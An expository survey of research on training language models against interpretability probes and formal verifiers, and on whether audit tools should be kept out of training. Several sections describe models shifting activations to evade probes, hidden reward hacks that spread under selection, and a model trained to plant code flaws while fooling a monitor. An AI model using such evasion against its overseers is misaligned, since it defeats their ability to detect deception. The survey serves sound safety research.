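A food recipe is better than instructions for a bomb, and the harmfulness score counts it as a success. But a developer may want a model that recognises a dangerous request and says so, and this training produced one that behaves as if it had misunderstood. A fresh probe classed one such recipe as harmless overall but gave its highest scores to the word "bomb". We can't tell from these scores whether the model still represented the dangerous meaning while it wrote about food, or whether the probe had just learned that the word is common in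 harmful text.

### Rewards from a frozen copy

Developers can also stop a model from shifting its activations away from a probe by reading a different model's activations. The developer saves a copy of the model before training and never changes it. The model in training writes a text, the frozen copy processes that text, and the probe reads the copy's activations. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026), which uses this method to train a model that generates tasks, explains that the model can't raise its reward by changing its own activations, because the reward depends only on the text and the frozen copy. The model can still learn to write text that misleads the probe.

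Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used a frozen copy to reduce hallucinations, meaning false claims that a model presents as fact. They work at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and trained Gemma 3 12B, a model from Google. The system worked in four steps:

1. As the model wrote a long answer, one probe located factual claims and another flagged those that were probably false.
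2. The model received each flagged claim in a separate conversation and chose to keep, retract or correct it.
3. A reward probe, reading the frozen copy, estimated whether the retraction or correction had dealt with the problem.
4. Reinforcement learning made responses with high rewards more likely.

The probes were trained on judgements from a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could search the web. Using Gemini for every reward would have cost about \$344,000 over the first 300 training steps, while the probes cost about \$3,800.

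The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%. For every 100 hallucinations by the original model, the reduction breaks down as follows:

$$100 - 10 - 35 - 13 = 42.$$

The trained model made 10 fewer false claims when it wrote without help. Another 35 disappeared because the system inserted corrections into the answer while the model was still writing, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. The corrections dealt with the last 13 directly.

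Of the 58-point reduction, only 10 points come from improvement in the model's unaided writing. The other 48 depend on keeping the probes and corrections running after training. Training contributes to those 48 too, because the model also got better at correcting itself. But the original model, with the same monitoring and inserted corrections, already achieved a reduction of roughly 31%, so training accounts for at most about 27 of the 58 points.

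The trained model made 63.4 factual claims per answer and the original made 63.6, so the 10-point improvement doesn't come from saying less. Scores on standard tests hardly changed. One weakness is that Gemini also judged the final results, so the probes could have learned some of Gemini's mistakes without the evaluation showing it. Prasad and colleagues checked samples by hand to limit this problem.

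They also tested whether the probes still worked on the trained model. They had the model write 32 candidate corrections for each flagged claim and used the reward probes to pick the best. The chosen corrections succeeded about equally often whether the probes read the frozen copy or the trained model. This was a single run, and it tested whether the probes could still rank corrections, not whether their scores had stayed accurate. The probes that flag false claims played no part in the reward. On the trained model's activations, 85% of the claims they flagged were false, and they caught 56% of all false claims.

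The result is encouraging, but using a frozen copy makes this test easier to pass. The model got no reward for shifting its activations, so training did not directly push it to make the probes less accurate. In this experiment, learning to correct mistakes was evidently also easier than writing text that fooled the probe, but Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that this might change with more training.

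### How the signal enters training

In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026), the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda distinguishes several ways to use a model's internals in training. A developer can add a probe's score to the loss and follow its gradient, use the score only as a reward, or alter the activations while the model trains. These methods give the optimizer different information about how to satisfy the probe.

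A model can most easily learn to evade a probe when training passes gradients through the probe, and the fixed probes in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* failed this way. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, saw a milder effect when they trained the one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on toxic internet comments. A penalty from a fixed probe reduced the share of toxic responses only from 38% to 35%, still above the 22% measured before any training. The AUROC of the probe used in training was 0.942 with the penalty and 0.974 without it. Fresh probes fitted to the penalized model reached 0.973.

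When the probe's score is used only as a reward, no gradient passes through the probe. Training samples several responses, compares their rewards and makes those with higher rewards more likely. If the probe reads the activations of the model being trained, an update can still reinforce internal states that happen to score well. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found that such a reward was enough to make a model shift its representations away from a probe. Dropping the responses the probe flagged from training avoided the shift, although the model could still exploit mistakes the probe had made from the start.

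A participant in the discussion of Nanda's post pointed out that ordinary reward models are almost the same as probes on a network's last layer, and that using them hasn't obviously damaged interpretability. This is only limited reassurance, because a reward model is usually a separate network that stays fixed, so it resembles a probe on a frozen copy more than a probe on the model being trained.

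A probe can also be used to choose the training examples. In a second experiment, Wehner and Fritz had the original model write five responses to each prompt. They used a probe to pick the least and most toxic responses, then trained the model to prefer the least toxic. This reduced toxic responses from 23% to 14%. Using a text classifier instead reduced them to 11%, but fresh probes then had an AUROC of only 0.770, compared with 0.926 after training on the probe's choices.

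So a method that never used a probe did more damage to probes than one that did. Wehner and Fritz suggest that training on the probe's choices favors keeping the features that the probe reads. But both methods trained the model only on pairs of texts, so their explanation works only if the probe picked pairs that differ in ways the model already represents clearly. They ran each condition once and describe the results as noisy. They also can't tell whether the model stopped representing toxic responses internally or only stopped writing them.

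Developers could also select which parts of a gradient the model learns from. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* gives the example of training on a text that solves maths problems in pirate-speak, which would teach the model both maths and pirate-speak. Interpretability tools can split the update into labelled directions, so a developer could try to keep the maths and discard the pirate-speak. If the update has a strength of 3 in the maths direction and 4 in the pirate-speak direction, removing the pirate-speak part changes it from $(3, 4)$ to $(3, 0)$.

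This simple version fails because the model still predicts the text better if it talks like a pirate. Later updates therefore find other directions that produce the same speech. Goodfire says that other algorithms avoid this problem by "not fighting backprop", meaning that they don't block something that the data keeps rewarding. (Backprop, or backpropagation, is the procedure that calculates the gradient.)

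Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, test several methods built on this idea. If people tend to prefer answers with a certain trait, training on their preferences will reinforce the trait even if nobody wants it. The developer can remove the trait's share of the signal in four places:

- in the data, by filtering out examples or tokens that show the trait;
- in the prompt, by asking for the trait during training only, so that the model has less reason to learn it as a general habit;
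- in the activations, by adding the trait's direction during training only, for the same reason;
- in the reward, by subtracting a score for the trait.

If $r$ is the original reward, $s$ the trait's score and $\lambda$ the strength of the correction, the new reward is

$$r' = r - \lambda s.$$

Suppose a flattering answer has a reward of 5 and a flattery score of 3, and a plain answer has a reward of 4 and a flattery score of 1. With $\lambda = 1$, the corrected rewards are 2 and 3, so training now favours the plain answer.

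Bhalla and colleagues first planted odd traits in a model, such as bringing up goblins, by rewriting examples for 5% of the prompts. The methods greatly reduced most of these traits, though filtering tokens worked less well on diffuse ones such as cheerfulness. They then tested the methods on a widely used preference dataset that made models more willing to comply with harmful requests. Changing the reward restored refusals most consistently across four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

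But the methods often changed more than their target. When the researchers tried to reduce one kind of formatting, such as bold text, the model also used fewer emojis and tables. A linear probe for one kind behaved more like a probe for heavy formatting in general. Using narrower features affected fewer other traits but also reduced the target less. A developer who trains on a probe for "dishonesty" may likewise be training on something broader.

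### Does refitting wear away readability?

Nanda expected that refitting a probe regularly during training would make the training more effective but make the model's representations hard to probe. If the probe stayed fixed, a developer could probably fit a new one after training. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, refitting did make training more effective, and new probes did work after training on a fixed one. But contrary to Nanda's prediction, new probes worked almost as well after training on refitted probes.

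Nanda argues that training will favour the easiest way to lower the score. Once refitting the probe rules out shifting the activations, the remaining ways are to change the behaviour or to make harmful and harmless text harder to separate.

A commenter on Nanda's post objected that if a refitted probe has been able to follow every shift in a model's representations so far, there is no particular reason to expect the next shift to be different. Nanda replied that repeated refitting puts much more pressure on the representations' probeability and will eventually destroy it.

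The experiment was too short to settle this. Training for harmlessness lasted 50 steps, with 16 responses of up to 256 tokens each, so the probes scored at most

$$50 \times 16 \times 256 = 204{,}800$$

tokens. Goodfire says that its frozen-copy method held up over billions of tokens of reinforcement learning, but it didn't refit the reward probe along the way. There is also a hint of the damage that Nanda predicted. When the researchers fitted completely new probes after every step, some later layers became harder to probe, though at least one layer always remained about as readable as before. I think this result is good evidence that brief training with updated probes can leave a property readable, and weak evidence about what a full-length training run would do.

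In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla and colleagues studied a different tool, a refusal direction, which makes a model refuse more when it is added to the activations. In one experiment, they added it during training on preferred answers, hoping to strengthen refusals, but the data trained the models to refuse less. Afterwards, the direction had less effect. A new direction calculated from the trained model was also weaker than the original had been before training, although the drop was smaller. Developers therefore can't assume that refitting a tool will always restore it.

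The direction survived better when they added it to the rejected answers instead. Some of these answers refused harmful requests, so the data trained the model to avoid refusing. Adding the direction already accounted for the refusals, so the model had less to unlearn. This supports Goodfire's view that a tool is more likely to survive if training doesn't have to work against it. But the developers knew what the data would train the model to do, so they could choose which answers to alter.

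Even if linear probes keep working, their accuracy is a limited test of whether a model remains readable. A high AUROC means some weighted sum of the activations still separates two sets of labelled examples. In the main test after training with updated probes, those examples came from the kind of data used to fit the probes, so the models were processing text they hadn't written. A model has to represent what a text is about to follow it, and harmful text often uses different words from harmless text. A probe could therefore stay accurate on these examples and still miss harmful plans that the model formed itself.

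A linear probe can also fail to find information that is still there, in a form that a non-linear probe or an activation oracle could read. When a probe succeeds, the model may represent the information without using it in its decision. Success also doesn't reveal the algorithm, since a probe might read the correct sum equally well from a Clock network and a Pizza network, which compute it differently.

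## Are there checks that training cannot fool?

Training can fool a probe because gradient descent can move the model towards cases where the probe is wrong. A sound verifier, by contrast, is a program that takes a network and a precisely stated property, such as "the output never exceeds 0.6 for any input between 0 and 1", and tries to prove that the network has that property. It may fail to prove a property that holds, but it never proves one that doesn't.

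If a developer rewards a model for passing such a check, training can make the property true or make the proof easier to find. It can also make the model less useful, since it is easy to prove things about a network that always outputs zero. But training can't produce a false proof, however it rearranges the activations.

### One function, two networks

Take a network with one input $x$ between 0 and 1 and the output

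$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(x - 0.5).$$

The second term is zero up to $x = 0.5$, so the output is $x$. Above that, the output is $x - (x - 0.5) = 0.5$. The true range is therefore 0 to 0.5.

Interval bound propagation, one of the simplest sound methods, calculates a range for each part of the network in turn. Here $\text{ReLU}(x)$ lies between 0 and 1, and $\text{ReLU}(x-0.5)$ lies between 0 and 0.5, so the difference must lie between $0 - 0.5 = -0.5$ and $1 - 0 = 1$. This range is correct but three times as wide as the true range, because the method ignores that both terms depend on the same $x$. The output could be −0.5 only if $x$ were 0 in the first term and 1 in the second.

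Now take

$$g(x) = 0.5 - \text{ReLU}(0.5 - x).$$

This computes the same function for every $x$ between 0 and 1. Since $0.5 - x$ lies between −0.5 and 0.5, its ReLU lies between 0 and 0.5, and the bound on the output is exactly 0 to 0.5. In one step, the method can prove that $g$ never exceeds 0.6, but it can't prove this for $f$.

A verifier can still prove it for $f$ by splitting the input range into pieces. Above 0.5, a piece of width $w$ gives a bound of $0.5 - w$ to $0.5 + w$, so five pieces of width 0.1 are enough there, and one more piece covers everything below 0.5. This takes only six calculations, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, and even a small colour image has thousands of inputs.

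Because $f$ and $g$ have the same outputs, neither a loss on behaviour nor tree regularisation can favour $g$ over $f$, but a loss that includes the interval bound can. However, the proof covers only the specified inputs. At $x = -1$, the first network outputs 0 and the second outputs −1.

An easily checked version of a network exists in general, but it may be too large to be practical. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) describes a result that extends the universal approximation property of neural networks to interval bounds, but says the constructed network is probably exponentially large.

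### Training image classifiers for proof

Most training of this kind has aimed to make image classifiers locally robust, meaning that no small change to an image changes the classifier's answer. A limit of 2/255 lets each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, change by up to 2.

The bounds take little computation. If a layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix $W$ and adds $b$, and the inputs lie within $r$ of a centre $c$, then the outputs lie within $|W|r$ of $Wc + b$, where $|W|$ is $W$ without its minus signs. After the last layer, the verifier compares the bounds on the scores. If "cat" must score between 2.0 and 3.0 and "dog" between 0.5 and 1.5, then "cat" wins by at least 0.5 for every allowed change to the input. If the upper bound for "dog" is 2.4 instead, the verifier can't prove that "cat" wins, even if "dog" never actually scores that high.

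Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, found that these bounds can be quite weak for networks in general, but that with a suitable loss and schedule a network adapts until they are tight. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, give the loss as

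$$\kappa L_{\text{clean}} + (1 - \kappa) L_{\text{ver}},$$

where $L_{\text{clean}}$ is the ordinary loss and $L_{\text{ver}}$ is the loss for the worst scores that the bounds allow. During training, $\kappa$ falls from 1 to 0 while the allowed change to the image grows from zero.

The reason this resists Goodhart's law is that $L_{\text{ver}}$ can't be lower than the true worst-case loss. Adversarial training uses only the worst change to each image that its search finds, which may not be the worst there is. So

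$$L_{\text{attack}} \le L_{\text{worst}} \le L_{\text{ver}}.$$

Training can lower $L_{\text{attack}}$ by making the network harder to attack with that particular search, but if it lowers $L_{\text{ver}}$ below a given level, the true worst case must be below that level too.

In *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018) trained networks for a different kind of verifier, one that considers the two states of each ReLU separately. A ReLU is stable if it is always on or always off for the inputs being checked. Each unstable ReLU can double the number of cases, so ten can give 1,024. Training for sparse weights was enough to make some intractable verification problems tractable, and training for stable ReLUs then made verification another 4 to 13 times faster. However, how easy a network is to check depends on the method.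 The networks $f$ and $g$ each have exactly one unstable ReLU, so counting unstable ReLUs wouldn't distinguish them.

A tool called Relusplitter rewrites a network into an equivalent one with more unstable neurons, to create harder tests for verifiers. For example, the value $z$ of an always-on neuron equals $c + \text{ReLU}(z - c) - \text{ReLU}(c - z)$ for any $c$, so the tool can replace one stable neuron with two that may be unstable.

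The best current training methods are no longer sound. Some mix $L_{\text{ver}}$ with $L_{\text{attack}}$, and others compute bounds for only a small part of the allowed region. The guarantee still holds because a slower, sound verifier checks the finished network. A developer can therefore train on a rough signal as long as the final check is sound.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for classifiers trained this way. The verifier had 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images per network. CIFAR-10 consists of small photographs in ten classes, and Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes.

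| Images and allowed change | Correct on unaltered images | Proved robust | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

Ordinary networks classify well over 90% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, so the guarantee comes with a large loss of accuracy, especially at 8/255. A wider network for the first row classified more images correctly (85.4%), but the verifier proved it robust on only 60.3% of images and left 14.3% undecided. The wider network could still be the more robust of the two, since its proved and undecided images add up to 74.6%, compared with 72.6% for the narrower one.

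Progress has also been slow for larger changes to the image. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned old and new methods equally carefully, networks trained with plain interval training could be proved robust on 35.35% of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, compared with 35.27% for MTL-IBP, a recent method. MTL-IBP classified more unaltered images correctly, 54.2% compared with 51.0%. Such scores are somewhat too high across the field, because researchers usually tune their settings on the test images.

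### Bugs and rounding

Even a sound method can give wrong results if the program that implements it has bugs. In the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues recorded incorrect results from 8 of 13 verifiers. Not all of these were false proofs, since the count includes missing or invalid counterexamples. One unfinished tool accounted for 955 of the incorrect results, partly because of a last-minute bug in how it reported counterexamples. The winner, α,β-CROWN, had one, and the runner-up had none, although its developers had written it in two months with an AI coding tool.

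Many proofs also treat a network as if it calculated with exact numbers, but computers round at every step, which can push a result very close to the limit across it.

If a developer trained a model to pass a verifier that had a bug, gradient descent might exploit the bug, as it exploits a probe's errors. One defence is to make the verifier write out its proof so that a simpler, separate program can check every step. The competition's organisers would like to require such proofs eventually. The proofs can be very large, but *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes a way to remove unneeded steps, which shrank proofs by 37% to 82% on average.

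### Proving that a transformer finds the largest number

Robustness proofs usually work from the network's arithmetic and don't require anyone to understand its algorithm. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tested whether understanding the algorithm leads to better proofs.

In one study, researchers trained 151 small transformers, each with a single attention head, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models were right 99.92% of the time on average. The researchers wanted to prove that a model's accuracy over all possible lists of four numbers is at least some number $b$.

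The simplest proof runs the model on all $64^4 \approx 16.8$ million lists. This gives the exact accuracy without requiring any understanding of how the model works, but quickly becomes impossible for longer lists. To find a shorter proof, the researchers worked out the model's algorithm. The attention head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, so 40 gets 3.4 times as much as 39 and nearly 500 times as much as 35.

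The first shortcut uses the structure of the attention head, which guarantees that if the model is right on certain simpler lists, it is also right on the full one. For the list 7, 50, 12, 30, the simpler lists keep the largest number, 50, and the last number, 30, and fill the other places with repeats of a single number, as in 7, 50, 7, 30. A proof then only has to check combinations of three numbers. The second shortcut uses the model's algorithm. Numbers well below the largest get so little attention that the proof can treat them as a group and assume the worst about what the model copies from them.

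| Proof | Approximate operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% |
| Combinations of three numbers | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Combinations of two, using the algorithm | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |

The second proof needs about four million times less computation than the first, and its bound is less than five percentage points weaker. The third needs 16 times less computation than the second, but its bound is much weaker. The researchers tried 102 proof strategies, and some of the short proofs proved almost nothing.

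A proof of this kind resembles the adversarial ablation used to test circuits, because it assumes the worst possible value for anything the explanation leaves out. A less faithful explanation leaves out more, so its bound should be weaker. As expected, among proofs of the same length, the bound tended to be stronger for models whose attention followed the simple rule more closely, although the correlation was loose.

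Worst-case assumptions also make long calculations hard to handle. Suppose that a layer can magnify an existing error by a factor of up to $K$ and that the explanation of each layer adds a new error $\eta$. The bound then grows as

$$\varepsilon_l = K \varepsilon_{l-1} + \eta.$$

With $K = 2$ and $\eta = 0.001$, the bound after ten layers is $0.001 \times (2^{10} - 1) \approx 1.02$, about a thousand times the error from one layer. Real errors often cancel, but we can't assume in the proof that they do without explaining why. Gross and colleagues ran into this problem even in a one-layer model, when they approximated four matrices separately and had to allow for the worst combination of the four errors. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why small errors don't build up.

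### Could proof length be a transparency metric?

Researchers already use compact proofs to score explanations. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) argues that its account of a family of small networks improves on earlier ones because it gives shorter proofs of tighter bounds. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a test of both accuracy and simplicity. An explanation has to be scored on both the tightness of the bound and the length of the proof, because running the network on every input gives a perfect bound but no insight, and an empty proof is as short as possible but proves nothing.

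A developer could train on this by fixing one proof strategy, which also fixes the amount of computation, and rewarding the model for a higher bound. Gross and colleagues' strategies suit this because each calculates a bound from the weights and includes an argument that the bound never exceeds the true accuracy of any model with that architecture. The bound therefore stays correct after training. They applied these strategies only to finished models, so nobody knows how well gradient descent would raise the bound.

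The guarantee would cover the model's accuracy but not its readability. A proof strategy written for "attend to the largest number and copy it" gives a low score to a model that finds the maximum by another method, however clear that method is. As in interchange intervention training, the developer chooses the algorithm in advance. Even a short proof can be a long list of inequalities that no person would call an explanation.

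Rewarding short proofs directly is harder. Finding the shortest proof is generally infeasible, so the metric would have to use the length of the shortest one found. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* shows that this length can shrink by more than half while the network stays the same. A search can miss a short proof and make a model look harder to verify than it is, but it can't make a model look easier to verify, because no proof it finds can be shorter than the shortest one.

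A bound on average accuracy also gives little information about rare behaviour. Even the 95.3% bound allows errors on nearly 800,000 lists. A model with a hidden trigger on just one list would still be more than 99.9999% accurate. Ruling out such a trigger requires a worst-case proof, one that covers every input.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) comes closest to training on a compact proof. A crosscoder is a separate network that describes a model's activations at many layers with one shared list of features. A proof based on it is simplest if only one feature matters to each neuron at a time, so the researchers trained the crosscoder with a penalty on the error from the other features. In a story-writing model with 33 million parameters, this raised the strongest feature's average share of a neuron's input from 30% to 60%, and the crosscoder reproduced the activations almost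 as well as it did without the penalty. But the researchers trained only the crosscoder, not the model, and the proof still gives no useful guarantee about the whole model.

### How far this reaches into language models

The networks in the 2026 verification competition range from about 100 parameters to 138 million, but the largest is an image classifier with an old, simple design. The vision transformers in one set have at most 76,000 parameters. The competition's language task uses a classifier with about 4,000 parameters, which receives sentences that a larger, unverified model has already turned into numbers.

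Two projects from September 2026 go further by proving narrower claims. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied attention heads in GPT-2, a language model from 2019. They tried to prove that the word a head attends to most stays the same under every small change to the numbers that represent the input. Earlier research had given two heads the same label, for attending to a repeated name. With changes of up to 0.0005, the proof succeeded on all 60 test sentences for one head and on only one sentence for the other. (The second head had matched its label on just 36 sentences to begin with.)

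Even changes of 0.001 to 0.002 are only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest different word, so the proofs don't cover replacing a single word. On a version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters, the method took about 45 minutes per example. For claims that span several layers, Zhang and colleagues also rely on an error estimate from sampling, multiplied by a safety factor. This is weaker than a proof, though they found no counterexample in 450 tests.

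In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) checked sparse autoencoders and transcoders, networks that researchers use as readable stand-ins for parts of a language model. They proved limits on how far a stand-in can differ from the original for any activations in a region around a sentence and its paraphrases. The limits were loose, especially in later layers. Training one of GPT-2's autoencoders to be verifiable reduced its limit by about 90%. Even so, only two or three of a sentence's 20 most active features were guaranteed to stay in the top 20 under paraphrase. GPT-2 itself may be part of the reason, since replacing a single word with a synonym changed its next-word prediction in 21% of cases.

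These proofs cover one layer at a time, because the verifiers can't yet follow the set of possible inputs through the whole model. A small limit also doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation. The toy transcoder that reproduced every activation but skipped a step would have passed this test on all 16 of its inputs.

### Properties that nobody has written down

A verifier can only check a property that is stated mathematically. "The label stays the same" and "the accuracy is at least 95%" are easy to state this way, but nobody appears to have done so for honesty or the absence of deception.

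A developer could define dishonesty as whatever a probe detects, then prove that the probe detects none across a whole region of inputs. The proof would be sound, but it would only cover the probe's output. If training had shifted the activations away from the probe's direction, as it did with the fixed probes for harmfulness, the verifier would correctly prove that the probe detects no dishonesty even though the model was still lying.

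Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, face the same problem with harmful text. Nobody can list every harmful response, so they let a classifier or a human moderator decide. They then calculate a minimum for the probability that a model gives a harmful response to one particular prompt. Suppose that the model writes a certain first token with probability 0.1, a certain second token after it with probability 0.02, and a certain third with probability 0.5. If the classifier judges these three tokens harmful, the probability of harm is at least

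$$0.1 \times 0.02 \times 0.5 = 0.001.$$

Searching more of the possible responses can only raise this minimum. The method works on current language models because it never has to consider every response. For the same reason, it can prove that a model is at least this dangerous but not that it is safe.

In principle, a sound proof could rule out even a trigger that nobody can construct, such as the factors of RSA-2048, because it covers every input in a range without listing them. But a verifier may not be able to find the proof. Proving even simple properties of neural networks is NP-complete, as Kaulen and colleagues note, so no known method is fast on every network. Cryptographic results also show that some networks can't be checked efficiently after training, even by someone who has all the weights. This is a reason to train models to be checkable rather than hope that a verifier can handle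 whatever ordinary training produces.

A developer who trains this way can also reject any model without a proof, much as Hubinger's overseer penalises a model it can't see into. This would rule out some harmless models, and the CIFAR-10 results suggest that the remaining models would be noticeably less capable.

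## Should the tools that audit a model be kept out of its training?

Nobody can define honesty mathematically, so developers who want to check for it depend on tools that may be wrong. They can train a model on such a tool, or hold the tool out and use it only to check the finished model. A held-out tool's results are informative because gradient descent has not adapted the model to the tool. Training on the tool may destroy that advantage.

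### The case for abstaining

The best-known statement of this worry is *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025) by Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI. Mowshowitz argues that developers should train only on a model's outputs, never on how the model produces them or on what an interpretability tool finds. Otherwise the model learns to hide its thinking from the tool, and developers can no longer see that thinking where they most need to. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, put it more briefly in 2022: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." Steven Byrnes quotes both in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026). He calls Mowshowitz's argument simple and entirely right, but defends an exception to it.

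How fast the tool loses its value depends on what the model already does. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* (2026), which argues for training on interpretability, gives an example in which a probe flags 16 of 32 attempts at a task as reward hacking. If the probe is accurate, nearly all of the other 16 are honest, so reinforcing them mostly teaches honesty. If one of those 16 is a hack the probe missed, removing the flagged attempts reduces hacking from 17 attempts in 32 (53%) to one in 16 (6%). But the probe, which caught 16 of the original 17 hacks, misses the one that remains.

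Hacks that the probe misses can also spread. Suppose that hacks always pass the task's tests, honest attempts pass half the time, and training keeps only unflagged attempts that pass. The ratio of honest attempts to hidden hacks starts at 15 to 1 and halves each round, so after four rounds hidden hacks outnumber honest attempts. In practice the model would also get better at the task, which would slow this down. An accurate probe therefore helps much more where honest work earns nearly as much reward as cheating.

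Bronson Schoen, replying to Nanda's *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, explained why internals might deserve special protection from training. A developer who trains on a model's behaviour can still check its written reasoning, and a developer who doubts that reasoning can check the activations that produced it. If the developer has also trained on the activations, there is no deeper level left to check.

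### Goodfire's two sets of tools

This became a public dispute in February 2026, when Goodfire set out its plan for "intentional design", the programme behind the pirate-speak example. The company wants to use interpretability tools to choose what a model learns from each piece of training data. Critics objected that this amounted to the forbidden technique. They argued that splitting an update into labelled parts wouldn't help, because the training pressure would shift to parts that were unlabelled or mislabelled.

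Goodfire has a commercial interest in the answer, and it announced a new round of investment the same month. One commenter on Nanda's post suspected that the company would earn its money by helping leading AI developers train on model internals, and couldn't see how else it would justify a valuation of over \$1.2 billion. Nanda doubted this. There are only about five such customers, and Nanda guessed that none would pay much more than \$25 million for research it could redo itself. (Nanda isn't a neutral party either, having worked on these methods and leading a team at Google DeepMind that is interested in them.)

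Goodfire accepts that training on interpretability tools could compromise them as an independent check. It suggests training with one set of tools and testing with another. Training tools have to use little compute because they run constantly, while a developer can examine a finished model slowly and thoroughly. A developer might therefore train with sparse autoencoders and transcoders, and use activation oracles and investigative AI agents only for testing.

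This works better the less the tools make the same mistakes. Suppose two tools each miss 10% of dishonest models, and training on the first leaves only the dishonest models it misses. The second tool still catches 90% of these if the tools' errors are independent, but only 20% if it misses 80% of what the first misses. Goodfire concedes that its most successful tools share an assumption about how models represent information, which limits how different the tools can be. It is more hopeful about activation oracles because they can express more complicated readings.

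There is some evidence that tools fail together. Szablewski and colleagues retrained some of their submarine-mentioning models on machine-written versions of the training text. The models mentioned submarines as often as before, but the results of every tool moved in the same direction, though by very different amounts. This covered only a few models, and nobody had trained them to evade a tool. A more direct test would train a model against one tool and measure how much worse the others become at finding the remaining misbehaviour. The experiments with updated probes were a partial test. Fresh probes still worked after training, but a fresh linear probe closely resembles the one used in training.

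*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) collects results that favour Goodfire's side. In an Anthropic experiment, researchers rewarded Sonnet 3.7 for planting flaws in code while evading a monitor. When the monitor had access to only the code, the model used its reasoning to design subtler flaws. When the monitor also had access to the reasoning, the model used that reasoning to argue that the flaws were harmless. When the model faced both monitors at once, reasoning no longer helped it succeed. In a study by FAR, a safety research organisation, models trained against a detector that caught fewer than about 70% of lies learned to evade it and lied more than 85% of the time. With a detector that caught over 80%, or with tighter limits on how far training could move the model, they lied less than 25% of the time. Strong and varied tools are evidently harder to evade. But the audit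 still has to find the remaining lies, and the detector used in training is the wrong tool for that.

### Is training on internals different from other training?

Nanda argues more broadly that all training optimises a proxy for what developers want. For example, a model trained on people's ratings of its answers can learn to exploit those ratings. Developers accept this when they train on a model's behaviour, so Nanda sees no fundamental reason to forbid training on its internals. Some goals may also be easier to specify in terms of internals, such as that a model should not behave well only because it recognises a test.

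Schoen's point about order is a good answer to this. It requires only that developers keep some accurate check in reserve, whether or not internals are special. Nanda replied that "internals" covers many tools, which may not all fail at once. Training might ruin linear probes but leave non-linear ones or activation oracles working, or ruin a probe for one concept and spare the rest. That would preserve a held-out check, if developers find out which tools still work before relying on them.

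Nanda thinks this is why the research should come first. He doesn't expect leading companies to train on internals soon, because it would complicate software they have carefully optimised. Another participant estimated that the change would take a few days. Schoen worried that if a method seems to stop reward hacking, companies will probably use it unless somebody has already shown that it makes models hide the hacking. OpenAI had to publish research to show this for training on written reasoning, and developers who meant to keep the reasoning out of training have since trained on it by accident.

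Nanda answered that other researchers could easily test whether a method causes hiding. It would be harder to show that the damaged tool mattered, because written reasoning is clearly useful to auditors but most readings of internals have not yet been shown to be. This is a fair defence of doing the research, but Schoen's prediction was about companies, and the argument does not justify a company adopting a method before the research is done.

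### Separating beliefs from desires

Byrnes agrees that rewarding language models for what a tool finds in them is almost certainly a bad idea, unless the tools become good enough to catch every bad thought. The exception would be a system that stores beliefs and desires separately, as Byrnes thinks the brain does. People feel good when they believe a distant friend is happy, so something in the brain must read beliefs and turn them into reward, but the reward doesn't directly change the belief.

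In a simplified version, beliefs about a plan form a list of numbers $b$, and desires are weights $w$ that score the plan as $w \cdot b$. The two entries of $b$ represent "helps the user" and "deceives the user". A plan that does both has $b = (1, 1)$, and with $w = (2, 0)$ it scores 2. If a tool detects the deception and a penalty changes the weights to $(2, -5)$, the score falls to −3, but the belief is still $(1, 1)$, so the tool can still read it. In a language model, gradient descent could instead change $b$, which the tool reads.

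In a later correction, Byrnes notes that if the system already has a plan for deception that the tool misses, the reward will reinforce that plan whenever it comes up, as with the hidden hacks above. Separation removes the direct pressure to develop new ways of hiding deception from the tool, but training can still select existing ones. Byrnes also points out that human sympathy fails in everyday life despite this arrangement. Current language models don't have this arrangement. A commenter suggested sending updates from an interpretability tool only to the weights responsible for desires, but nobody knows whether a language model has such weights or how to create them without losing performance.

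### Rejecting models instead of shaping them

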